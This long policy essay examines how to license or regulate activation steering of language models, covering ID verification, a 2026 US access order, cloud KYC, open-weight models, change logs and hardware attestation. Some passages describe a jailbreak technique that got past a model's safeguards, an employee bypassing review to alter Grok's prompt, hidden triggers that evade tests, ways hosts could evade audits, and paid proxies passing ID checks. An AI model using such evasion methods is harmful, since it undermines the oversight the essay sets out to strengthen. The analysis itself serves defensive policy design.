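OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), businesses that build on its models had to provide a government ID from a supported country to unlock advanced models and extra features.

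By October 2026 OpenAI had separate checks for businesses and individuals, and some products needed both. Its *API Organization Verification* tells businesses to have ready their legal name, address, official documents and, if asked, a tax or registration number. They must also describe their activities or what they intend to use OpenAI for. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records and screen the business for risk. An individual needs an original, unexpired ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation.

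Anthropic's checks are more recent. *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may face a check when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, digital IDs or student cards, and may also ask for a live selfie. Between June and August 2026 it added a check for organisations, asking for their legal name, address and registration number.

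SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, the privacy policy due to take effect on 8 July would apply only to a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. The help page allows for more than the spokesperson described. Anthropic hasn't published how many people it checks or how many fail.

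An outside firm, Persona, collects and keeps the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them on Persona's system, for example during an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them to train models. The data can include a template of the user's facial geometry, according to the privacy policy quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but the help page doesn't give a period, as ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* points out. The omission matters because users can't change a leaked face template the way they can change a leaked password.

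Neither company's list includes a qualification or a test. OpenAI's question about intended use comes closest to asking what the customer will do with a model, but a careless customer can answer it honestly without revealing that they are careless.

### Complaints of wrongful exclusion

Some people say the checks have shut them out by mistake. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes using a Taiwanese identity card written in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer changed the account to match the English name on a passport but couldn't try again, and got what looked like automated replies from support. In another thread on the forum, *"Organization could not be verified"*, a user with a valid ID and a slightly old photo reports being locked out after two attempts. Another user in that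 thread says OpenAI reset their check.

OpenAI's current rules leave less room for that. Staff can't manually override a result, and OpenAI won't give further details about a particular decision. Some applicants may get a retry or an appeal, and those who fail keep whatever access they already had. The Taiwanese developer would keep access to the older models but not get the newer ones.

The most serious complaints came from Russian passport holders in October 2026. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who paid for Claude and used it for work. The user said Anthropic blocked the account immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport, two days after taking a subscription payment. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One of them published a letter,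 apparently from Anthropic, which said that automated systems had detected many "signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them, but didn't specify the violations. Another user appealed the ban unsuccessfully.

Anthropic had not commented, and the cause of the bans is unclear. Its published policy restricts access by country, not citizenship, and some people with Chinese passports passed the checks although China is also unsupported. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone was responsible. People who were banned are also much more likely to post about it than people who passed.

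The rules may explain some of the cases. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) lists who can't use Claude: people physically in an unsupported country, companies registered or controlled from there, and those companies' employees, wherever they live. A Russian programmer in Tbilisi who works remotely for a Moscow firm is therefore barred, but one who works for a Georgian firm is not. Their passports don't show this difference, because a passport records nationality, while the rules depend on location, employer and ownership. If Anthropic treats a Russian passport as a warning sign, it will flag some people the rules bar and some they don't. The complainants can't find out whether it does this.

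People who are barred may be able to pay someone else to pass the check for them. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports that middlemen in Russia charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get an account verified, and that they pay a small fee to citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, recruited on building sites, to complete the check. The story comes from a Telegram channel, so it is weak evidence for the prices or the size of the trade. Such a trade is plausible, though, because a selfie shows only that the person holding the passport is its owner, not who will use the account.

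### The June 2026 directive

For a little under three weeks in 2026, access to Anthropic's best models depended on nationality. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order applied both inside the United States and abroad and, as RUSI notes, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

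According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a prompting technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards. With it, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then found in tests that older and weaker models could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

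On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day.

If nationality checks had already been in place, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. But the checks would also have made the order much easier to tolerate. Without them, a government can exclude foreigners only by cutting off its own citizens, which gives it a strong reason to back down.

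Nationality also had little to do with the problem. Amazon is an American company and a partner of Anthropic's, and its researchers reported what they found. A criminal of any nationality could have used the same trick, and the eventual remedy was a better filter. The order also covered Anthropic's own staff, which is more worrying for steering. Read literally, it would have stopped a foreign safety researcher, regardless of skill or record, from running tests that suppress a model's signs of recognising an evaluation.

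### Should cloud providers check their customers?

Companies that rent out computers could check customers' identities instead of companies that sell models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed this because training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, which few companies can supply. The US government would set a threshold of computing power and update it as technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would need enough expertise to run the scheme with the industry, and other countries would have to join, or customers could rent elsewhere. The scheme was meant to add to other controls and to burden developers outside frontier AI as little as possible.

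In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a similar rule. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run identification programmes for foreign customers, as firms in some other industries already do. Providers would also have had to report any deal that could let a foreigner train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that wilful blindness would have counted as knowing about such a deal, so a provider couldn't have escaped the duty by not asking.

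The rule rested on two presidential orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked one of them, Joe Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which was based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule or formal withdrawal seems to have followed.

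Since 19 November 2026, American export controls have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips in a third country. The rule differs from the 2024 proposal, but a data centre can hardly comply without finding out who owns its customers.

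Identity checks on cloud customers would do little to control steering. Finding a steering vector takes so little computing power that any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would exempt this work too. Serving a large model to the public takes many chips for months, so a cloud provider could at least learn who was renting them. But to learn whether the customer was adding vectors to the model's activations, the provider would have to inspect the customer's software, which most customers would refuse to allow.

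### What banks have learned

Banks have much more experience with know-your-customer (KYC) checks than AI companies do, and the results are discouraging if the aim is to stop crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), put the money laundered worldwide in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion. It estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of illicit flows, and probably around 0.2%, which would be roughly $3 billion. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), the financial crime researcher Ronald Pol calculated that anti-money-laundering controls as a whole affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

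These figures cover all the controls on money laundering, of which KYC is only one part, and they are unreliable because nobody can count laundered money, so the denominator is an educated guess. The amount seized is also a poor measure of what KYC does. It leaves out fraudsters who never opened an account because the bank wanted a passport, and those whom police caught by following a payment. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report and estimated that more than 72% of their investigators and other relevant staff had used banks' reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. But investigators can use a report without it helping to solve the case. A fair test would compare two similar countries, one with KYC and one without, but most countries adopted the controls under international pressure at around the same time.

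The same office studied 11 American banks, which each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018 on complying with the main anti-money-laundering law. This came to about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest. Small hosts of AI models would probably face the same disadvantage, though they could pay a firm like Persona for each check instead of setting up a department.

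KYC also excludes honest people. In the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2017*, about a fifth of the world's 1.7 billion adults without an account gave a lack of documents as one reason. Others have the wrong kind of documents. Meduza's *Russian clients living in the E.U. struggle to regain banking access* (2025) describes how the online bank Revolut froze accounts of Russian and Belarusian citizens to comply with EU sanctions adopted on 23 October that year. Customers who tried to prove that they lived in the EU ran into technical faults, and some couldn't reach their money for days. The article covers one episode at one bank and doesn't give the number of customers affected, but the pattern resembles the complaints about Claude a year later.

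### Why most of the people a check flags are innocent

Wrongful exclusion doesn't require a bad check. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access to a model and 100 of them are malicious. A check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It flags

0.90 × 100 = 90 malicious applicants

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 innocent ones

The share of flagged applicants who are malicious is therefore

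90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the company bans everyone the check flags, it bans 111 innocent people for each malicious one, and ten malicious applicants still get in. If it instead spends half an hour reviewing each flagged case, the work takes about 5,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for three people.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Malicious people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Malicious share |
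|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The check catches every malicious applicant | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, not 1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 of the applicants are malicious, not 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

Catching more abusers barely improves an identity check. Wrongly flagging fewer honest people helps much more, as does checking a group that contains more abusers. This supports the approach Anthropic's spokesperson described, of checking accounts that monitoring has already flagged, since those accounts probably include a higher share of abusers than the general public. But the identity check has to rely on different evidence from the monitoring. If a Russian passport and a Russian internet address both count against the same person, the company has in effect counted one fact twice.

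The figures are invented, and 90% is a generous assumption. An identity check can detect false papers but can't reveal what someone intends to do, so a fraudster with a genuine passport and no criminal record will pass.

Identity checks are easier to manage for steering than for chatbots in one respect, because far fewer customers want steering. If 2,000 companies applied to steer a host's models, a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 20 of them. One employee could phone all 20 in a couple of days and ask for another document.

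### Deterrence, tracing and bans

Identity checks can still deter people from abuse. A marketing agency that has given a host its director's passport knows that the police could trace the director, and may hesitate to slant an assistant's answers for a client. The effect is probably strongest on people with a business or a career to lose. Someone who has paid a stranger to pass the check for them has much less to fear. No AI company seems to have published evidence on how many abusers its checks deter.

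Identity checks are most useful after something has gone wrong. A log might show that account 4417 steered a shopping assistant towards one make of van from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. on a Tuesday. Without an identity check, the account may be traceable only to an email address that anybody could have made up, whereas a check links it to a registered company and a person who had authority to act for it. The name is also much less useful without the log. Neither helps if the host itself is slanting the assistant's answers, because a host doesn't report itself. To deal with that, a public authority would need to know who the hosts are, which it could learn from a simple register.

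Identity checks also make bans harder to evade. Without them, a customer banned by a host can open another account the same afternoon. OpenAI's rule of one organisation per person makes this harder. A licensing authority would need the same kind of check, since revoking an engineer's licence achieves little if the engineer can apply again under another name. But a banned customer can still go to another host unless hosts share their ban lists. If they did, the Russian programmer in New Zealand could lose access to every host because of one company's mistake, so a shared list would need an appeal process whose decisions bind every host.

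## What can a licence do once a model's weights are public?

Identity checks, contracts and logs all depend on a company controlling the user's access to the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can load it with free software and add a vector at any layer, offline if they like, so the developer never receives a request it could refuse or record. Llama-3-8B takes up about 4 gigabytes if the user rounds each weight to half a byte, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall released weights, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

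A licence for operators would apply only once someone offered the steered model or the edited file to other people, and an authority has little chance of noticing anything before then. The authority could enforce a licence only when others become involved: when someone publishes the weights, a large company hosts them, someone rents computers to run them, or the public starts using the result.

### How good and how popular open models are

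By one measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. Open-weight models would matter less if the gap were years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on an index of benchmark tests and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

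The lag depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Open models are further behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened over the summer. The gap hardly matters for some kinds of steering, such as making a model recommend one make of van slightly too often, which would work as well on a model from last spring as on the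 latest one.

Open models are also popular. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that they made up eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August, and that Chinese companies built seven of the eight. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many models. Its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they probably exaggerate the open models' share. In a survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

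### Checks at publication

A government could require tests before a developer releases a model's weights, and developers sometimes leave a gap before release in which testers could work. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Another Chinese company, Z.ai, said it would hold back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks for more security checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), finished assessing the previous version, GLM-5.2, 22 days after its release, so any alarming finding would have come after copies had spread around the world.

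Testing the original file also reveals little about what people will add to it later. A check at publication is more useful for altered copies. Suppose someone edits an open model and uploads the new version to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Both files are public, so anyone can subtract one from the other. If the editor has replaced a bias b with b + αv, the difference is

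(b + αv) − b = αv

which is the steering vector itself, at its chosen strength. An inspector would still have to run the model to find out what the vector does. The editor could also hide it by retraining the whole file slightly, so that every number differs.

A publisher can avoid the check by posting the weights on a website in another country. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that an American ban on models that fail a safety assessment could apply to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and would keep ordinary businesses away from those models. MacCarthy rejects the objection that only criminals would then have them, because governments ban guns and pirated material despite the same problem. But MacCarthy accepts that the US could not easily enforce the ban against hosts outside its jurisdiction, and recommends cooperation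 with China.

That defence works better for a few dangerous models than for steering, because anyone with a copy of a permitted model can easily make a new steering vector. Requiring a licence to publish would also be the part of a licensing scheme most open to a free-speech challenge.

### Checks on large hosts

Many businesses that use open models pay a host to run them rather than downloading them. An authority can locate and fine a large host, which also has customers to lose. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. An authority could license these hosts, inspect their logs and check which employees can add steering vectors.

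According to Sharma, Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 already require large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. This is a private contract, not a public licence, but it shows that a rule can apply to large hosts without applying to hobbyists.

Auditors also have an advantage with open models. Camargo proved that a different, unadjusted model could have produced any given pattern of answers. But if a host claims to be running a particular public file, an auditor can run the same file and see what the probabilities should be. For the question about vans, the public model outputs "reliable" with probability 0.4, and the host has raised this to 0.8. In 20 answers, the host's version would output "reliable" about 16 times. The public model would do so 16 or more times in only about one in 3,000 sets of 20 answers.

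A subtler slant takes longer to find. If the host raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.44, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance needs about

n = 7.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,200

answers, which is still cheap. The test shows only that something differs. The host may have added a hidden prompt or rounded the weights to save memory, so the auditor would then need to look at its servers. A host could also avoid the comparison by giving the model a new name and not disclosing which file it started from. A licence could forbid that by requiring hosts to tell the authority.

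### Checks on rented computing power

The largest open models are hard to run at home. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Storing them takes 28 chips that have 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Most people who want to serve such a model have to rent the chips.

A cloud provider could ask anyone who rents that many chips for more than a month whether they are serving a model to the public, and pass the answer to the authority. The answer wouldn't reveal any steering vectors.

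Customers could avoid a threshold for rented computing power by buying their own chips, renting abroad or using a smaller model. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that runs on a single server is ten points below the top score on a general index, and the best that runs on one chip is 23 points below. Small models are also improving, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those able to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The threshold would thus cover fewer of the capable models each year unless the authority kept lowering it, which would bring in more customers whom it has no reason to regulate.

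### Checks when the public can use the model

China already requires permission before an AI service opens to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that every such service must pass a security assessment and file with the national internet regulator. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and products must show their filing numbers. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist providers.

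The Chinese rules also control what chatbots say, and American courts would probably reject that part. The filing system is still a useful precedent. Chinese companies have kept publishing the world's most popular open weights while it has been in force, so a duty on public services evidently doesn't have to stop developers from releasing models.

The authority could ask each service which model it runs, whether it steers the model, and how the steered version performed in tests. This would catch changes that fall far below the EU's computing threshold. Unregistered services would be easier to find than private users, since a service that wants customers has to advertise, though some would operate from abroad. A registered service could also start steering after it filed, so the authority would need to make repeat visits and require services to report changes.

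### Would a licence drive people to open models?

If a licence applied only to closed models, a company could avoid the expense by switching to an open model, where nobody would check its work. If enough companies did this, the licence could make steering more dangerous overall.

How many is enough depends on how well the licence works. Let f₀ be the share of steered closed models with a serious fault before the licence, f₁ the share afterwards, and f₂ the share among steered open models. The licence does more harm than good if the fraction of companies that switch is greater than

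s = (f₀ − f₁) ÷ (f₂ − f₁)

If f₀ is 10% and f₂ is 15% (both figures are invented), a licence that halves faults to 5% still helps as long as fewer than half the companies switch. If the licence cuts faults by only 18%, about as much as licensing seems to have reduced deaths among midwives' patients, f₁ is 8.2% and the licence helps only if fewer than about 26% of companies switch. Licences in most occupations have had smaller effects, or none that researchers could detect, so even modest switching could cancel the benefit.

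Graylin and Rosenwasser offer some evidence that companies switch. Within days of the American government ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. They also report that Chinese open models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

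The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody trains a model in a few days. The order could have affected the advertising but hardly the decision to build the model. Most of the rise on OpenRouter also came before June, and low prices could explain much of it. Mozilla's survey is probably better evidence that switching would be easy, because half the developers already use both open and closed models. But the survey also found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling.

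A licence for closed models alone would drive few people to open ones, because the leading developers don't appear to let customers steer their closed models. A company that wants to steer has probably chosen an open model already. The licence would mostly cover the developers' own staff, who won't switch to an open model to avoid it, and it would miss the hosts and customers who do most of the steering outside the big laboratories.

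A law could instead require a licence for anyone who serves a steered model to the public, whether they got the weights from their own laboratory or from Hugging Face. Driving licences in Britain work similarly. People need one to drive on public roads but not in a private field, regardless of who built the car. Under such a law, switching to an open model would no longer avoid the requirement, although moving to another country might.

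The comparison with cars fails in two ways. First, police can see a car and read its number plate, but nobody outside the host can see a steering vector. A Chinese filing number is similar to a number plate, but it identifies the service, not what the operator is doing to it. Second, a car in a field can't hit a pedestrian in town, but a fraudster can steer a model at home and send scam emails anywhere. A licence for public services would cover the tutoring company and the host that sells a slant, while the fraudster would already be breaking the law.

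### Export controls on weights

American export controls have come closest to requiring a licence for weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the computing used for Llama-3-8B. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the control exempted any "published" model. Under this rule, a company might have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to post them online for everyone.

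The exemption was a practical concession. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* explains that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication, and adds that the department isn't enforcing the control anyway. An article in Just Security similarly describes controls on open models as probably "porous and ineffective". It recommends instead that developers assess each model's risks and choose how to release it accordingly.

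Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A steering licence would have the same limits, because it needs someone who can still refuse access, such as a developer that hasn't yet released the weights or a host that runs them.

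*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the end of the June order against Anthropic as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain when similar models are available elsewhere. The availability of similar models may be part of why the order ended, but Anthropic's new filter probably mattered too.

The US government has since moved away from restricting open models. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban and decided against it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models. The next restrictions could come from China, where Sharma says the government is reportedly considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness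 against control. Chinese export controls would slow the supply of new open models, but people could keep steering the copies they already have.

### What researchers would lose

Open models serve people whom commercial developers may neglect. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline, from a model small enough to run on the phone. No host is involved, so a licence for hosts wouldn't affect these farmers. A licence to publish the model might deprive them of it if its developers couldn't afford one.

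Research on steering depends heavily on open weights. The studies of side effects described earlier used open models, and an outsider who doubts what a developer reports about steering usually has to try to reproduce the findings on an open model.

The small gap between open and closed models makes research on open models more valuable. If the best open model is three months behind, a fault that researchers find in it may well exist in the closed models people are using now. The small gap also gives criminals a better model to steer. An authority could reduce this conflict between supporting research and preventing misuse by licensing only public services and leaving publication and private research alone, though it would have to accept that it could not prevent some private misuse.

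## How do the options compare on the same cases?

A licence, an identity check and a tier of access all control who may steer a model, but a law could instead regulate the changes themselves, whoever makes them. English building rules work partly this way. A householder with no qualifications may remove a load-bearing wall, but an inspector has to check the beam that replaces it. For steering, the law might require a second person's approval, a record of each change, tests before users see the result, and disclosure of any paid influence.

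### Approval by a second person

Anthropic already has a rule like this, which it called "two-party control" in a May 2025 account of its security. An employee who needs access to a model's weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers and a cryptographic signature. Anthropic did not require or expect these measures to stop sophisticated insiders.

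An engineer can steer a model without copying its weights, so a rule for steering would also have to cover the settings on the servers that run it. The rule would have to be hard to ignore, and software that blocks unapproved changes is safer than relying on employees to seek approval. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), an xAI employee told Grok to disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, without asking anyone at the company. Users, who could read Grok's prompt, noticed the instruction and complained, and xAI removed it. Three months later, someone bypassed xAI's review to make the change about South Africa.

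It also matters who picks the approver. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 would knowingly approve a secret slant. If a dishonest engineer can ask any of 200 colleagues, the chance that at least one would agree is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If the software picks the colleague at random, the chance is 0.1%. An honest colleague can't judge a vector by reading it, so the approver also needs to see test results.

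### Change logs

The usual way to protect a log from later tampering is to chain its entries together:

f_n = H(entry n, f_(n−1))

The function H computes a digital fingerprint, and f_n is the fingerprint stored with entry n. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and all later ones. The company therefore needs to send an outsider only its latest fingerprint, say every evening. Camargo proposes a tamper-evident log for steering and similar settings, with independent reviewers who compare the settings with what the company has declared.

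Chaining doesn't reveal a change that nobody entered in the log. To catch such a change, a reviewer needs evidence of what the servers actually ran.

### Testing before release

A sensible test compares the steered model with the unsteered one on the intended change, on unrelated skills, on safeguards and in every language the company sells in. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that what a steering vector appears to control depends on how researchers test it, including how they label the possible answers. A shop whose customers write in full sentences should therefore test the model with full sentences rather than multiple-choice questions.

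Tests are poor at finding behaviour that somebody has hidden. *ServeGuard* (2026) points out that benchmark scores don't help detect a change that takes effect only when a particular trigger appears. If the trigger appears in one in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of including it.

Two vectors that are harmless separately may do damage together, and a host that has tested 20 vectors one at a time has 190 possible pairs. The rule could let hosts combine only vectors they have tested together. It would also need to set a maximum strength for each vector, or a host could test a vector at low strength and serve it at a higher one.

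### Disclosure and liability

Some existing laws could serve as models for disclosure. Under American guidance on endorsements, people should disclose commercial ties that might affect how consumers take a recommendation, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires some openness about how online platforms rank what users see. Camargo suggests extending the idea to AI assistants, so that users can tell when payment has materially influenced a recommendation. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour and meet the Act's conditions on harm. A slant that barely affects each user may fall outside the ban, even if it affects millions.

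If every steered answer carried a label, users would soon ignore the labels, as they do cookie notices. It would be more useful to tell users about paid or political steering and leave the vectors that shorten answers to the auditors.

Under liability, operators pay for the harm they cause. Nobody has to approve anything in advance, which suits a field that changes quickly. But the victim has to notice the harm and prove who caused it, and the operator must have enough money to pay. A contract may also limit the claim, as Goodfire's does.

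### How mature is attestation?

Attestation provides the evidence that a log lacks. The most practical kind uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer's chips that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) shows how a public agency could use this to assess grant applications. The agency signs a list of fingerprints for the approved model, prompt and marking scheme, and publishes it in a permanent log. An independent verifier then checks that the running system matches the list. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further by tying the model, the input and the system prompt to a particular output.

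The hardware has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that Nvidia's H100 chips left their main memory and the links between chips unprotected, and that no cloud company yet offered the newer B100 in a protected configuration. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run a model with 229 billion weights on several sealed B200 chips (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Sealing the chips reduced output by about 1% to 3% with careful software set-up, compared with 30% to 40% with standard set-ups. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured speed and did not test whether an attacker could break the seal. Other parts of the field are at an earlier stage. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in a simulated computer, with a stand-in for the model's fingerprint.

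The hardware measures the software when it starts, which is a problem for steering. If approved software lets an engineer send a steering vector with each request, as IBM's add-on for vLLM does, the measurement is the same whatever the engineer sends. Camargo's design adds the time and a fingerprint of the current steering settings to the signed statement. The software would also have to reject any vector missing from those settings.

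An auditor who has the model's weights can use a cheaper method and replay its answers. The answers rarely repeat exactly, because tiny rounding differences add up. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that ran the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. In *DiFR*'s own method, the host and the auditor use the same random seed, so more than 98% of tokens match, and the auditor measures how far the rest deviate. The method needed 300 tokens to detect that a host had rounded the weights to four bits each. The paper tested rounding, sampling errors and simulated bugs, so we don't know how well the method would detect a gentle steering vector.

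A cryptographic proof would let customers check a closed model without seeing its weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. The newest attempt, Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), took 450 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights. An ordinary processor can check such a proof in about 10 milliseconds.

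Song's system is meant to catch hosts that save money by running a cheaper model. By default, it is guaranteed to catch a host only if at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, break the rules. A vector added at one of 36 layers would disturb about 3% of them, so the guarantee would not cover it. Song could lower the threshold, but even at 10% the proof takes 6.6 times as much computation.

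Signed receipts are the cheapest option. *AEX* (2026) sets out a format in which companies that pass on a request can sign a record of how they changed it. Song objects that a receipt is only a statement by the company under suspicion.

A large host could therefore prove today, at modest cost, which software it started. Proving that nobody steered a given answer is still a research problem. Camargo adds that attestation can show that the model ran with the declared settings, but not that those settings were fair.

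### Six options and four cases

The table rates six options on four cases. Three of the cases involve preventing harm, while in the fourth, the academic's, the aim is to let useful research go ahead safely. The ratings are judgements based mostly on evidence from other fields, because nobody has tried any of these options as a legal requirement for steering.

| Option | Lab employee secretly alters a public model | Business steers its assistant badly | Academic studies a closed model | Host serves an altered open model |
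|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal licence | Weak | Some help | Mostly a burden | Weak |
| Licence for the organisation | Some help | Some help | Some help | Strong for large hosts |
| Tiered access | Some help | Some help | Strong, if a tier allows steering | None |
| Structured access | Some help | Strong | Strong | None |
| KYC | None | None | Some help | Weak |
| Rules on the change | Strong | Strong | Some help | Strong within the country |

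**An engineer at a large developer** adds a vector that makes a public chatbot slightly kinder about one political party. The engineer would pass both an exam and a KYC check. Tiers can reduce how many staff can steer the live model, and an internal interface can record what they do. Rules on the change itself go further, because the engineer would have to recruit a randomly chosen colleague or break the software that enforces approval. Attestation might then reveal settings that don't match the log.

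These rules fail if the company's management orders the slant, because the second person will approve it and the log will stay private. An outside auditor is then the main protection. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A licence for the organisation could make such audits compulsory and require them to cover steering.

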